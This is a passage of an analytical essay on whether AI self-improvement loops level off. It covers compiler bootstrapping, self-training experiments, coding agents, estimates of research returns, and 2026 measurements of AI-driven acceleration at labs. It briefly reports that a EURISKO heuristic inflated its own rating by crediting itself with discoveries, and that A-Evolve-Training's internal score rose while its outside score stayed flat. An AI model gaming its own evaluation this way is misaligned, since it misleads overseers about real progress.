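Stalled progress is considerably stronger evidence of a ceiling when it occurs across methods and teams that are truly independent. Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of stalling temporarily in a given year, for unrelated reasons. All three will stall in the same year less than 3% of the time, so if they do, a common limit is a serious possibility. But if all three depend on the same data, a shortage will stall them together, and the chance goes back up to 30%. In 2024 three companies reported trouble at about the same time, but their reports were closer to one piece of evidence than three, because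 all three companies were scaling up pretraining on much the same kinds of text.

The best evidence of a ceiling is a slowdown close to a limit that somebody derived in advance. For sorting by comparisons the limit is a theorem, and a method within 2.4% of it has little room left to improve, however fast it improved before. Engineering limits are weaker evidence because people may find a way around their assumptions. Dennard's 1974 paper pointed out that leakage would not shrink along with the transistor. This correctly identified the obstacle to higher clock speeds but did not set a limit on throughput. The date of the derivation also matters, because someone who looks for a limit after progress has slowed will tend to find one near the current level.

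A derived limit can also be evidence against a ceiling. In 2025 chips were still about three million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows, so that limit could not explain a stall in efficiency near that level.

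## Measured gains in programs that improve themselves

Researchers have recorded the gain from each round of self-improvement for several recent programs. Each record usually covers only two or three gains, which is rarely enough to show whether the total is finite. The records do show how quickly gains have shrunk so far, and in some experiments researchers changed one part of the improvement loop to find out why they shrank.

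### Two older cases

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Because a compiler is also a program with source code, it can compile itself. GCC, a widely used free compiler, does this in its standard build. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build compiles GCC three times: first with the compiler already on the computer, then with the newly built GCC, and then with the GCC from the second step.

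The second version may run faster than the first, because GCC may generate faster code than the computer's old compiler did. The third and later versions bring no further gain in speed. The first two versions come from the same source code, so they should translate any given program into the same instructions. When each of them compiles GCC, the results, which are the second and third versions, should therefore match. GCC's developers use this as a test, and if the two differ, they suspect a serious bug.

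In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*, the writer Ted Chiang used self-compiling compilers as an example of self-improvement that doesn't keep accelerating. A compiler that compiles itself can run faster, but it generates the same code as before until someone writes a better compiler. The example is good evidence against the idea that applying a program to itself is enough for an intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that write code because, unlike a compiler, they can change their own source code.

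GCC can gain a little more speed from new information about how it runs. Its developers can record which parts of the compiler run most often, then use that record when compiling it again. In tests with version 3.3, this made GCC about 7% faster at compiling C programs. Repeating the procedure on the same source code would produce much the same record, so there is little reason to expect another 7%.

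Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that applied heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored them in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so heuristics could modify each other and themselves. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller, and he won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win because he had steered the search.

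The self-modification was less successful. Useful new heuristics became rare, and some changes only exploited the way the program rated its heuristics. One heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those that had made valuable discoveries. Lenat came to think that such programs needed far more background knowledge, and in 1984 he began a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. There is no record of EURISKO's successive gains on a fixed scale, so its history is evidence of a slowdown but not of any particular decay rate.

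### Learning from one's own best answers

Language models can improve by training on answers they wrote themselves, provided they are better at recognising good answers than at writing them. For example, a model that solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time has about a 98% chance of writing at least one right answer in eight independent attempts. If it could always pick out a right answer when it has written one, almost all of its chosen answers would be correct, and training on them would make it more likely to be right at the first attempt. If it could only pick at random, 40% of the chosen answers would be correct and it would learn nothing new.

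Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is lower when the language model assigns a higher probability to its answers. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is for answers taken at random. The verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, is for the answers that the language model selects from several candidates. The gap between them, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, drives the improvement of both:

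dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts rounds of training and α, β, k and b are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the gap changes:

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier and the gap narrows. Improvement stops when G reaches b/k, which may be above zero. Until then, progress follows the simplest of the earlier growth equations with a ceiling, so the gains form a geometric series with gain ratio q = e^(−k(α−β)), and the solver's total improvement is

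α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k),

where G₀ is the starting gap.

Suppose the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70, α is twice β, the gap stops closing at 10, and q is 1/2.

| Rounds of training | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 3 | 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 |
| Limit | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier improves too. But the solver never catches up with the verifier, and both level off.

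This ceiling depends on the assumption that α exceeds β. If α and β were equal, the gap would never narrow, and the solver's uncertainty would fall at a constant rate until it reached zero, its lowest possible value. The equations also imply that, of two language models with equally good verifiers, the one that starts out worse at solving ends up better, because its wider gap produces larger improvements in both abilities. This is hard to believe for large gaps. Sun and colleagues present the equations as a description of what they observe and don't derive them from how neural networks learn.

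In one set of experiments, small open language models trained for ten rounds on selected answers they had generated to mathematics problems. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and from 73.4% to 88.5% on the easier GSM8K. Both gains were measured on the problems used in training. An exponential curve accounted for more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty. In a separate test on a billion-parameter language model, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per round. At that rate, each gain would be about 0.78 times the previous one (q ≈ 0.78), and all the gains would add up to about 4.6 times the first.

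As with any curve fit, this is only moderate support for a ceiling. Uncertainty is also a risky measure of ability, because a language model that gives the same answer every time is very certain even if the answer is wrong. Accuracy also rose in these experiments, so the models didn't just become more confident. But first-attempt accuracy can also rise because a model narrows its range of answers and more often gives correct ones that it already gave sometimes.

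In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested self-training on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle, judged each solution repeatedly, and trained on the solutions for which its judgements mostly agreed. After one round, it solved more puzzles at the first attempt, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. Training had mainly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

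The researchers also repeated the loop. The table gives the best result in each round, and the result when they marked that round's solutions against the true answers.

| Round | Accuracy when Gemma judges its own solutions | Gain | Accuracy if true answers replace Gemma's judgements in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.0% | | |
| 1 | 40.7% | 9.7 points | 46.6% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 2.6 points | 53.2% |
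| 3 | 44.1% | 0.8 points | 52.6% |

The ratios between successive gains are nearly constant, at 0.27 and 0.31. Extrapolating from the last three levels gives a ceiling of about 44.5%. The third gain is smaller than its measurement error, so the ceiling is uncertain, but the slowdown itself is large.

The right-hand column shows that the limit came from the quality of Gemma's judgements. After two rounds of judging itself, the language model gained only 0.8 points from a third, but it gained 9.3 points if that round used the true answers, so it could still learn and the test still had room for higher scores. This comparison, recommended earlier for telling an exhausted method from a real ceiling, suggests that the method was exhausted.

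Larger language models may judge their own solutions well enough to avoid most of this loss. Qi and colleagues also had the language model revise its solutions in response to its own criticism. This raised the 12-billion-parameter Gemma from 47.5% to 52.8% in one round, compared with 53.6% when solutions were marked against the true answers. The one-billion-parameter version gained nothing from criticising itself. Results were also weaker on problems whose answers are harder to check. When the four-billion-parameter version trained on a broad collection of reasoning questions, its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by only 1.6 points.

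### A loop with a free and exact checker

If poor judgement causes the plateau, a perfect checker should remove it. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a loop in which checking takes negligible compute and is always correct. The tasks involve short programs that transform text, such as extracting part of a name or an email address. The language model is given two input-output examples and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen. An interpreter runs the program and checks the results exactly.

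A computer can easily generate tasks by writing a random program and running it to get the examples. In each round, the language model, a compressed version of Qwen3-4B, attempted new tasks. Strozzi kept the programs that passed the checks and trained the next version on them. Strozzi used no larger model, so any gain had to come from this loop.

The score is the percentage of 200 fixed test tasks that the language model solves at least once in eight attempts. There were two sets of tasks: easy ones, which need programs with up to three components, and hard ones, which allow four, more than any program used in training had. Strozzi ran the procedure four times, with two rounds of self-training each. On easy tasks, the average gain fell from 7.2 percentage points in the first round to 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, it fell from 5.1 to 2.8.

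The average gains across the runs fell, but Strozzi's claim that gains shrank in every run seems too strong for the hard tasks. In the first run, the gain on hard tasks was 3.2 points and then 3.9, averaged over six ways of choosing the visible examples. With the choice used to compare the four runs, the number of hard tasks solved rose from 76 to 84 and then 92, a gain of eight each time.

The 100% maximum doesn't explain why the gains shrank. The language model started at about 46% on easy tasks and 38% on hard ones, which left plenty of room to improve, and the gains also shrink when measured by the odds of success.

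Two gains are too few to determine how the series continues, because a fixed ratio and a power law both fit them exactly, as the next table shows.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gains | 7.2, 1.9 | 5.1, 2.8 |
| Fixed ratio, q | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Third gain, with a fixed ratio | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total still to come, with a fixed ratio | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Power law, p | 1.92 | 0.87 |
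| Third gain, with a power law | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Total still to come, with a power law | 3.3 | no limit |

For the easy tasks, both curves imply a finite total, though one leaves almost five times as much still to gain as the other. For the hard tasks, the fixed ratio leaves 3.4 points still to gain, while the power law has p below 1, so its gains have no finite sum. A third round would hardly help to choose between the two curves, because their predictions for it differ by about half a point, or one task out of 200, and the second gain varied by more than a point between runs. The power law can't continue forever on this scale, since it would pass 100% after roughly a thousand rounds, but that limit comes from the test's maximum score.

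Strozzi found better evidence of a limit by giving the language model more attempts. The next table compares the original model with the version produced by two rounds of self-training.

| | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

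In all four runs, the trained version is ahead with eight attempts, but the original overtakes it with 64. On easy tasks, going from eight attempts to 64 adds 22 points for the original but only 8.5 for the trained version. Training had shifted the output toward the usual solutions and away from rare ones. Qi and colleagues found little change at 32 attempts, so the loss of variety isn't always this severe, but training didn't much increase what the language model could solve with many attempts in either experiment.

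This is to be expected, because the loop can train only on solutions that the language model has produced, so a task the model never solves contributes nothing. The model's success rate with many attempts, which researchers can measure before the loop starts, is therefore a rough guide to how much the loop can improve it. The trained model could exceed that rate, because 64 attempts don't find everything the language model can produce, and practice on some tasks might help with others. Here, though, the trained model's score with eight attempts stayed well below it.

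The study covers one language model, one small programming language and two rounds. Strozzi also warns that the exact checker might be part of the cause, since it rewards only programs that already work and does not encourage exploration.

### Agents that revise code

The loops described so far change the language model itself, but coding agents usually leave the model unchanged and revise their work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who prove that the gains in a bounded quality score must have a finite total, also ask what could raise the bound. They distinguish the trained model from its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, tests and instructions. They argue that revision eventually stops producing gains if the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. Rewriting the scaffold might enlarge that set even without retraining the model.

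For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check changes it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a frozen model still sets an eventual ceiling, whatever scaffold surrounds it, and write that a growing scaffold whose gains shrink will still level off. This follows from the assumed ceiling but not from the shrinking gains, since gains of 1/n shrink at every step and still add up to an unlimited total.

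The main experiment used 55 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of software problems. Agents based on two Claude models had four rounds to fix each bug. The score was the fraction of tests passed, and the researchers tracked the best score so far. The last column shows how much further rounds would add if the gain ratio stayed fixed, estimated from the final two gains.

| Model | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Estimated further gain |
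|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 0.02 |

Each of Sonnet's gains is a bit less than half the one before, so its estimate looks sensible. Haiku's estimate is more than twice its total gain so far, because its last two gains are nearly equal. If Haiku's third gain had been 0.030 instead of 0.033, its estimate would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.15.

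The averages also include problems that the agent had already solved, which can add only zeros. Excluding them, the share of attempts that improved fell from 42% to 36% and then 22% for Sonnet, and went from 16% to 7% and then 9% for Haiku. The agent might be getting no worse at revising, because the problems left at the end are also the hardest. The harness, the program that runs the agent, stopped as soon as an attempt succeeded, so nobody knows what later rounds would have done for the solved problems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out both difficulties and recommend running every round on a fixed set of problems.

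Scoring errors nearly put a false limit on the results. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran their scorer on 50 solutions known to be correct, and it rejected 23 of them. Even a perfect agent would have scored only 54%. The researchers corrected the main faults and chose a new set of problems.

If the system only picks the best answer, adding agents would not raise its ceiling above the level of the best single agent, though it might reach that level sooner. A majority vote can beat every individual agent, but only if the agents fail on different problems. In a test with 30 agents from the same model family, most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and some problems were not solved by any agent.

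The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), commits changed fewer lines as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before. By itself, this decline might look like a self-improving process approaching its limit.

But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.86. Programmers tend to make large changes first and then polish, and they stop when the job is done. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of gain, because a one-line fix can achieve more than a thousand-line change. The comparison therefore removes most of the apparent evidence for a ceiling specific to AI. Such a ceiling could still exist, since the same curve could have different causes in the two groups.

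Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to separate the causes. It would keep the model fixed and give it better scaffolds one at a time. The first scaffold would have no tools, the next could run tests, another could search code, and the last could write new tools and keep them. If their hypothesis is right, each scaffold that adds new abilities should raise the number of problems the agent can solve given many attempts.

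### How much outside information a loop needs

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a claim by the computer scientist Hector Zenil that a self-training system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls to zero over time. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) now call that formulation too strong, because the outcome depends on how quickly the share falls.

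A language model that trains only to imitate its predecessor's output can at best copy the predecessor exactly, even with unlimited data. Imitation therefore gives it no way to improve, just as a compiler doesn't become better by recompiling the same source code.

Next they add outside information. Let P be the pattern in the outside data, Q the pattern produced by the system in generation t, and a the share of outside data in that generation's training. The next generation is a mixture:

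next Q = aP + (1 − a)Q

Each generation multiplies the remaining difference between the system and the outside data by 1 − a. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fractions left after each step multiply to

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... = 1/(t + 1)

after t generations. This goes to zero, so the system comes to match the outside data even though the share of outside data also goes to zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product is

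3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ...

and approaches 1/2. Half of the original difference then remains forever.

As long as no single share is 100%, the difference disappears exactly when the shares add up to infinity. The same test separates gains of 1/n, whose total has no limit, from gains of 1/n², whose total does. The outside influence can therefore fade away and still eliminate the difference, provided it fades slowly enough.

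In this account, degeneration comes from limited samples. Suppose each generation learns only from N random examples of the previous generation's output, and diversity is the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each generation loses 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 examples, that is 1% per generation, so half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. Rare outputs are especially vulnerable, because once a sample misses one, later generations can't recover it.

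Zenil and colleagues stress how narrow this result is. It assumes that each generation discards all earlier data and learns from a fixed number of random examples, with no selection for quality. Developers can keep old data, add new data and filter what the system produces. If the number of examples grows quickly enough with each generation, the losses add up to a finite total and some diversity survives even without outside data.

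They also define outside information broadly. It includes human writing, the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, the results of running code, and physical experiments. A chess program can generate all its own games and still learn, because the rules determine who wins. The loop needs something that can show the system is wrong without relying on the system's own assessment.

An outside signal doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement. In the mixture equation, the outside data prevent degeneration but also limit improvement, because the system approaches P and then stops. Strozzi's interpreter is about as reliable as an outside signal can be, and the average gains in that loop still shrank. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its original version did, which is that a loop needs outside information to improve dependably but may or may not level off once it has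 it.

### Closed loops compared with open ones

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that across the field, too, loops with more reliable checking signals have generally improved more. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. It ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests that run code, trained judges, and a system's confidence in its own answers.

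One study it describes had language models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over those rounds, and the models were mostly rewording what they had written. After a single outside check was added in the third round, the revisions began to make progress again. This resembles Gemma's jump when true answers replaced its own judgements, although the amount of change in an answer is a weaker measure than accuracy.

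The source of new tools also matters. In a benchmark of reusable skills (written procedures with accompanying code), skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference. An agent can therefore keep adding to its own library without becoming more capable. The survey also describes several later methods for improving the skills that language models write, so this result may already be out of date.

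A self-improvement loop can become unstable even when its results are checked reliably. In one series of coding experiments, a language model trained by trial and reward, with tests deciding whether its code worked. Its first-attempt success rate rose and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero. A curve that assumes gains shrink but never turn negative would not have predicted the collapse.

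The most direct evidence against an early ceiling comes from longer training. Strozzi discusses ProRL, a study that ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks. It reported that the trained model had a higher success rate than the original at every number of attempts, including on problems the original never solved. If that is right, what the original model can solve in many attempts is not a general limit on self-training.

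Strozzi reasonably doubts such results, because an old ability can look new if the first test was too small to detect it. In the text-program experiment, some types of task seemed impossible at first because the language model solved none of the three to five examples in the test. With more examples, its success rate on the same types was between 5% and 38%. But small samples don't explain why ProRL's success rates rose at every number of attempts, the opposite of what happened in Strozzi's own loop. ProRL's longer training, wider range of tasks and encouragement to explore are possible reasons.

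A-Evolve-Training is another loop that kept working. Over several weeks, it ran four rounds of further training on a language model with 30 billion parameters. Without human involvement, it proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It ranked eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

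During the A-Evolve-Training run, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its score on the outside test stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a sign that a candidate might be unreliable. A heuristic in EURISKO had similarly inflated its own rating, but A-Evolve-Training had an outside score for comparison. People had still chosen its goal and the range of changes it could try.

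Neither ProRL nor A-Evolve-Training rules out a ceiling at a higher level. The survey reports A-Evolve-Training's final result but not its gain in each of the four rounds, so the ratio of each gain to the previous one cannot be calculated.

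## Whether the gains from automated AI research are shrinking

Self-training experiments follow one model for a few rounds. A much larger improvement loop runs across the AI laboratories, where people and AI systems use computing power to build better AI systems, which then do more of the research. Nobody can rerun this loop under controlled conditions. Because its staff, chips and budgets keep growing, its gains can increase from year to year even as the gain per unit of research input shrinks.

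### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software counts as doubling when it becomes twice as efficient or when its abilities improve by an equivalent amount.

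Their illustration starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and by the geometric formula infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

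Before AI research is automated, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency gain of 28% a year. As a proxy for research effort, they use American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though they warn that this figure is especially rough. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

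| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition more weight than the other fields that Epoch AI analysed, because it is closer to today's leading AI. The efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and found a 90% range for r of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise this range to about 1 to 4, because improvements made after the main training run multiply the earlier ones and because efficiency figures don't include new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

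The last adjustment addresses the most serious weakness in the data, which is that computing power grew throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Each increase in scale may also have made new easy discoveries possible, and this would stop once the number of chips stopped growing. The image-recognition figure measures the computation needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the computation needed to run one. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and the final range includes values above and below 1.

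### What an r below 1 implies

If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r stays at 0.7, a thousandfold improvement takes about four and a half years and a millionfold improvement about 91 years. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress has no ceiling. Efficiency grows roughly as time to the power 2.3, so the absolute gain in efficiency is larger each month than the month before.

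A ceiling requires r to fall towards zero. Eth and Davidson assume it eventually will, because a fixed amount of hardware must have some limit, but they don't know how quickly it will fall. They see no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research.

Software efficiency may have no ceiling even if r falls to zero. Each doubling of effort yields r doublings of software efficiency, so the total gain is the sum of r's values over successive doublings of effort. If those values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they add up to two doublings, and software never becomes more than four times as efficient, but if they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total has no limit. The published estimates give only one average value of r for each field, so they provide very little evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

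### Measurements from late 2026

The most detailed study of a single laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the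 estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

On this index, the yearly gain has probably grown, though the evidence depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. The internal models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend.

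METR's time horizons point the same way. Kinniment and colleagues found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate as every seven months, so the gains have grown even on a logarithmic scale. METR also added harder tasks, which restored some room to measure further gains. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

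These tasks may still overstate how much models have improved at AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find progress on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgement is improving, but a laboratory that has automated its coding might still have to wait for people to choose good experiments.

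Epoch AI's index also shows a recent acceleration. In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace a 5-point gain would take more than four months, but this one came within about ten weeks of GPT-6 Astra's announcement. A single result could be a fluke, but Epoch AI soon found that GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, roughly tied it. Because the index combines many tests, one saturated test doesn't cap it, provided Epoch AI keeps finding harder ones. But the index measures only what a model can do, not how much research went into it, so it can't separate better returns from larger inputs.

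In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

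However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are compatible, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a lot and still only keep progress at its old pace. He might also have been referring to work done after the October report. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, because "a major factor" could mean almost any amount.

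### Steady gains from growing inputs

A steady yearly gain can hide steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a laboratory has already put one unit of research into a problem. It uses another unit in the first year and doubles its yearly input through year 4, gaining 14 points in each of those four years. From year 5, it holds its yearly input constant.

| Year | Research input | Gain | Gain per unit of input |
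|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.2 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.8 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.7 | 0.46 |

During the first four years, the gain per unit of input halves every year, but this doesn't imply a ceiling because the laboratory also doubles the number of units it uses each year. The table assumes that every doubling of cumulative input adds 14 points, both before and after the budget freezes. With a constant budget, the yearly gains shrink roughly as one over the number of years, but their total still has no limit. Someone who saw only the third column might mistake the effect of the frozen budget for a ceiling.

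At Anthropic, the gains per year seem to have grown while the gains per unit of research labour shrank. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it takes to double the overall pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra thinks the labour required may now be about ten times, because researchers have since used up more of the easy ideas.

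On these numbers, ten times the labour produces twice the progress, so progress per unit of labour falls by four fifths. This is partly because, in the model, extra labour helps less when computing power for experiments doesn't grow with it. The fall isn't direct evidence that the available improvements are running out.

The size of the increase in labour is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. Kwa (2026) used an earlier figure of eightfold, based on how much code contributors at Anthropic were merging per day compared with 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

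### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But laboratories also use computing power to test ideas before a main training run. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR didn't rule out growth in this research compute as an explanation.

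Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers much more productive, a laboratory has good reason to give them more computing power, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and computing power for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI labour and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

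This calculation assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. But a laboratory may have to take chips from paying customers or from training, and each extra chip it takes then costs more than the last. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. AI's contribution could also be counted differently. If AI is the reason a laboratory buys more computing power, the extra progress is still part of the feedback loop, but the loop then needs a growing supply of chips.

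Money for those chips has also been growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Even if neither company's growth rate changes, the combined rate rises toward tenfold as Anthropic's share of the revenue increases, then levels off. An acceleration in research spending caused by this shift would be temporary.

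### Could limited computing power stop the loop?

If every useful idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, then adding AI researchers stops helping once all the chips are busy. In Tadepalli's model, more labour still helps when research compute is fixed, but less than proportionally. Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times makes it about 12.6 times as fast.

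Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's finding rules out the strictest version of the computing-power bottleneck. He argues that extra labour roughly doubled progress even though computing power wasn't growing any faster than before. He still considers it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later, and describes the evidence for ever-accelerating progress as far from overwhelming.

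Davidson's argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by moving more chips into research. METR expected no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding research compute, not that it can manage without more. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't tell which explanation fits better.

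Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a fixed stock of chips might support more research than expected. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Careful AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also replace some large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These savings make progress less likely to halt early, though some discoveries may appear only at a large scale. Like other bottlenecks, a shortage of computing power would slow research without necessarily limiting its total progress.

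### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the current process as "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI but losses and friction reduce the benefit of each cycle.

Whether such losses create a ceiling depends on how strong the feedback would be without them. Suppose each gain would otherwise lead to another 1.1 times as large, and friction removes a fifth of that next gain. The gain ratio falls to 0.88, and the gains add up to about 8.3 times the first. If the next gain would otherwise be 1.5 times as large, the same loss leaves a ratio of 1.2, and the gains keep growing. Establishing a ceiling therefore requires measuring the losses and comparing them with the feedback. Better systems might reduce some of the losses, for instance by writing code with fewer bugs.

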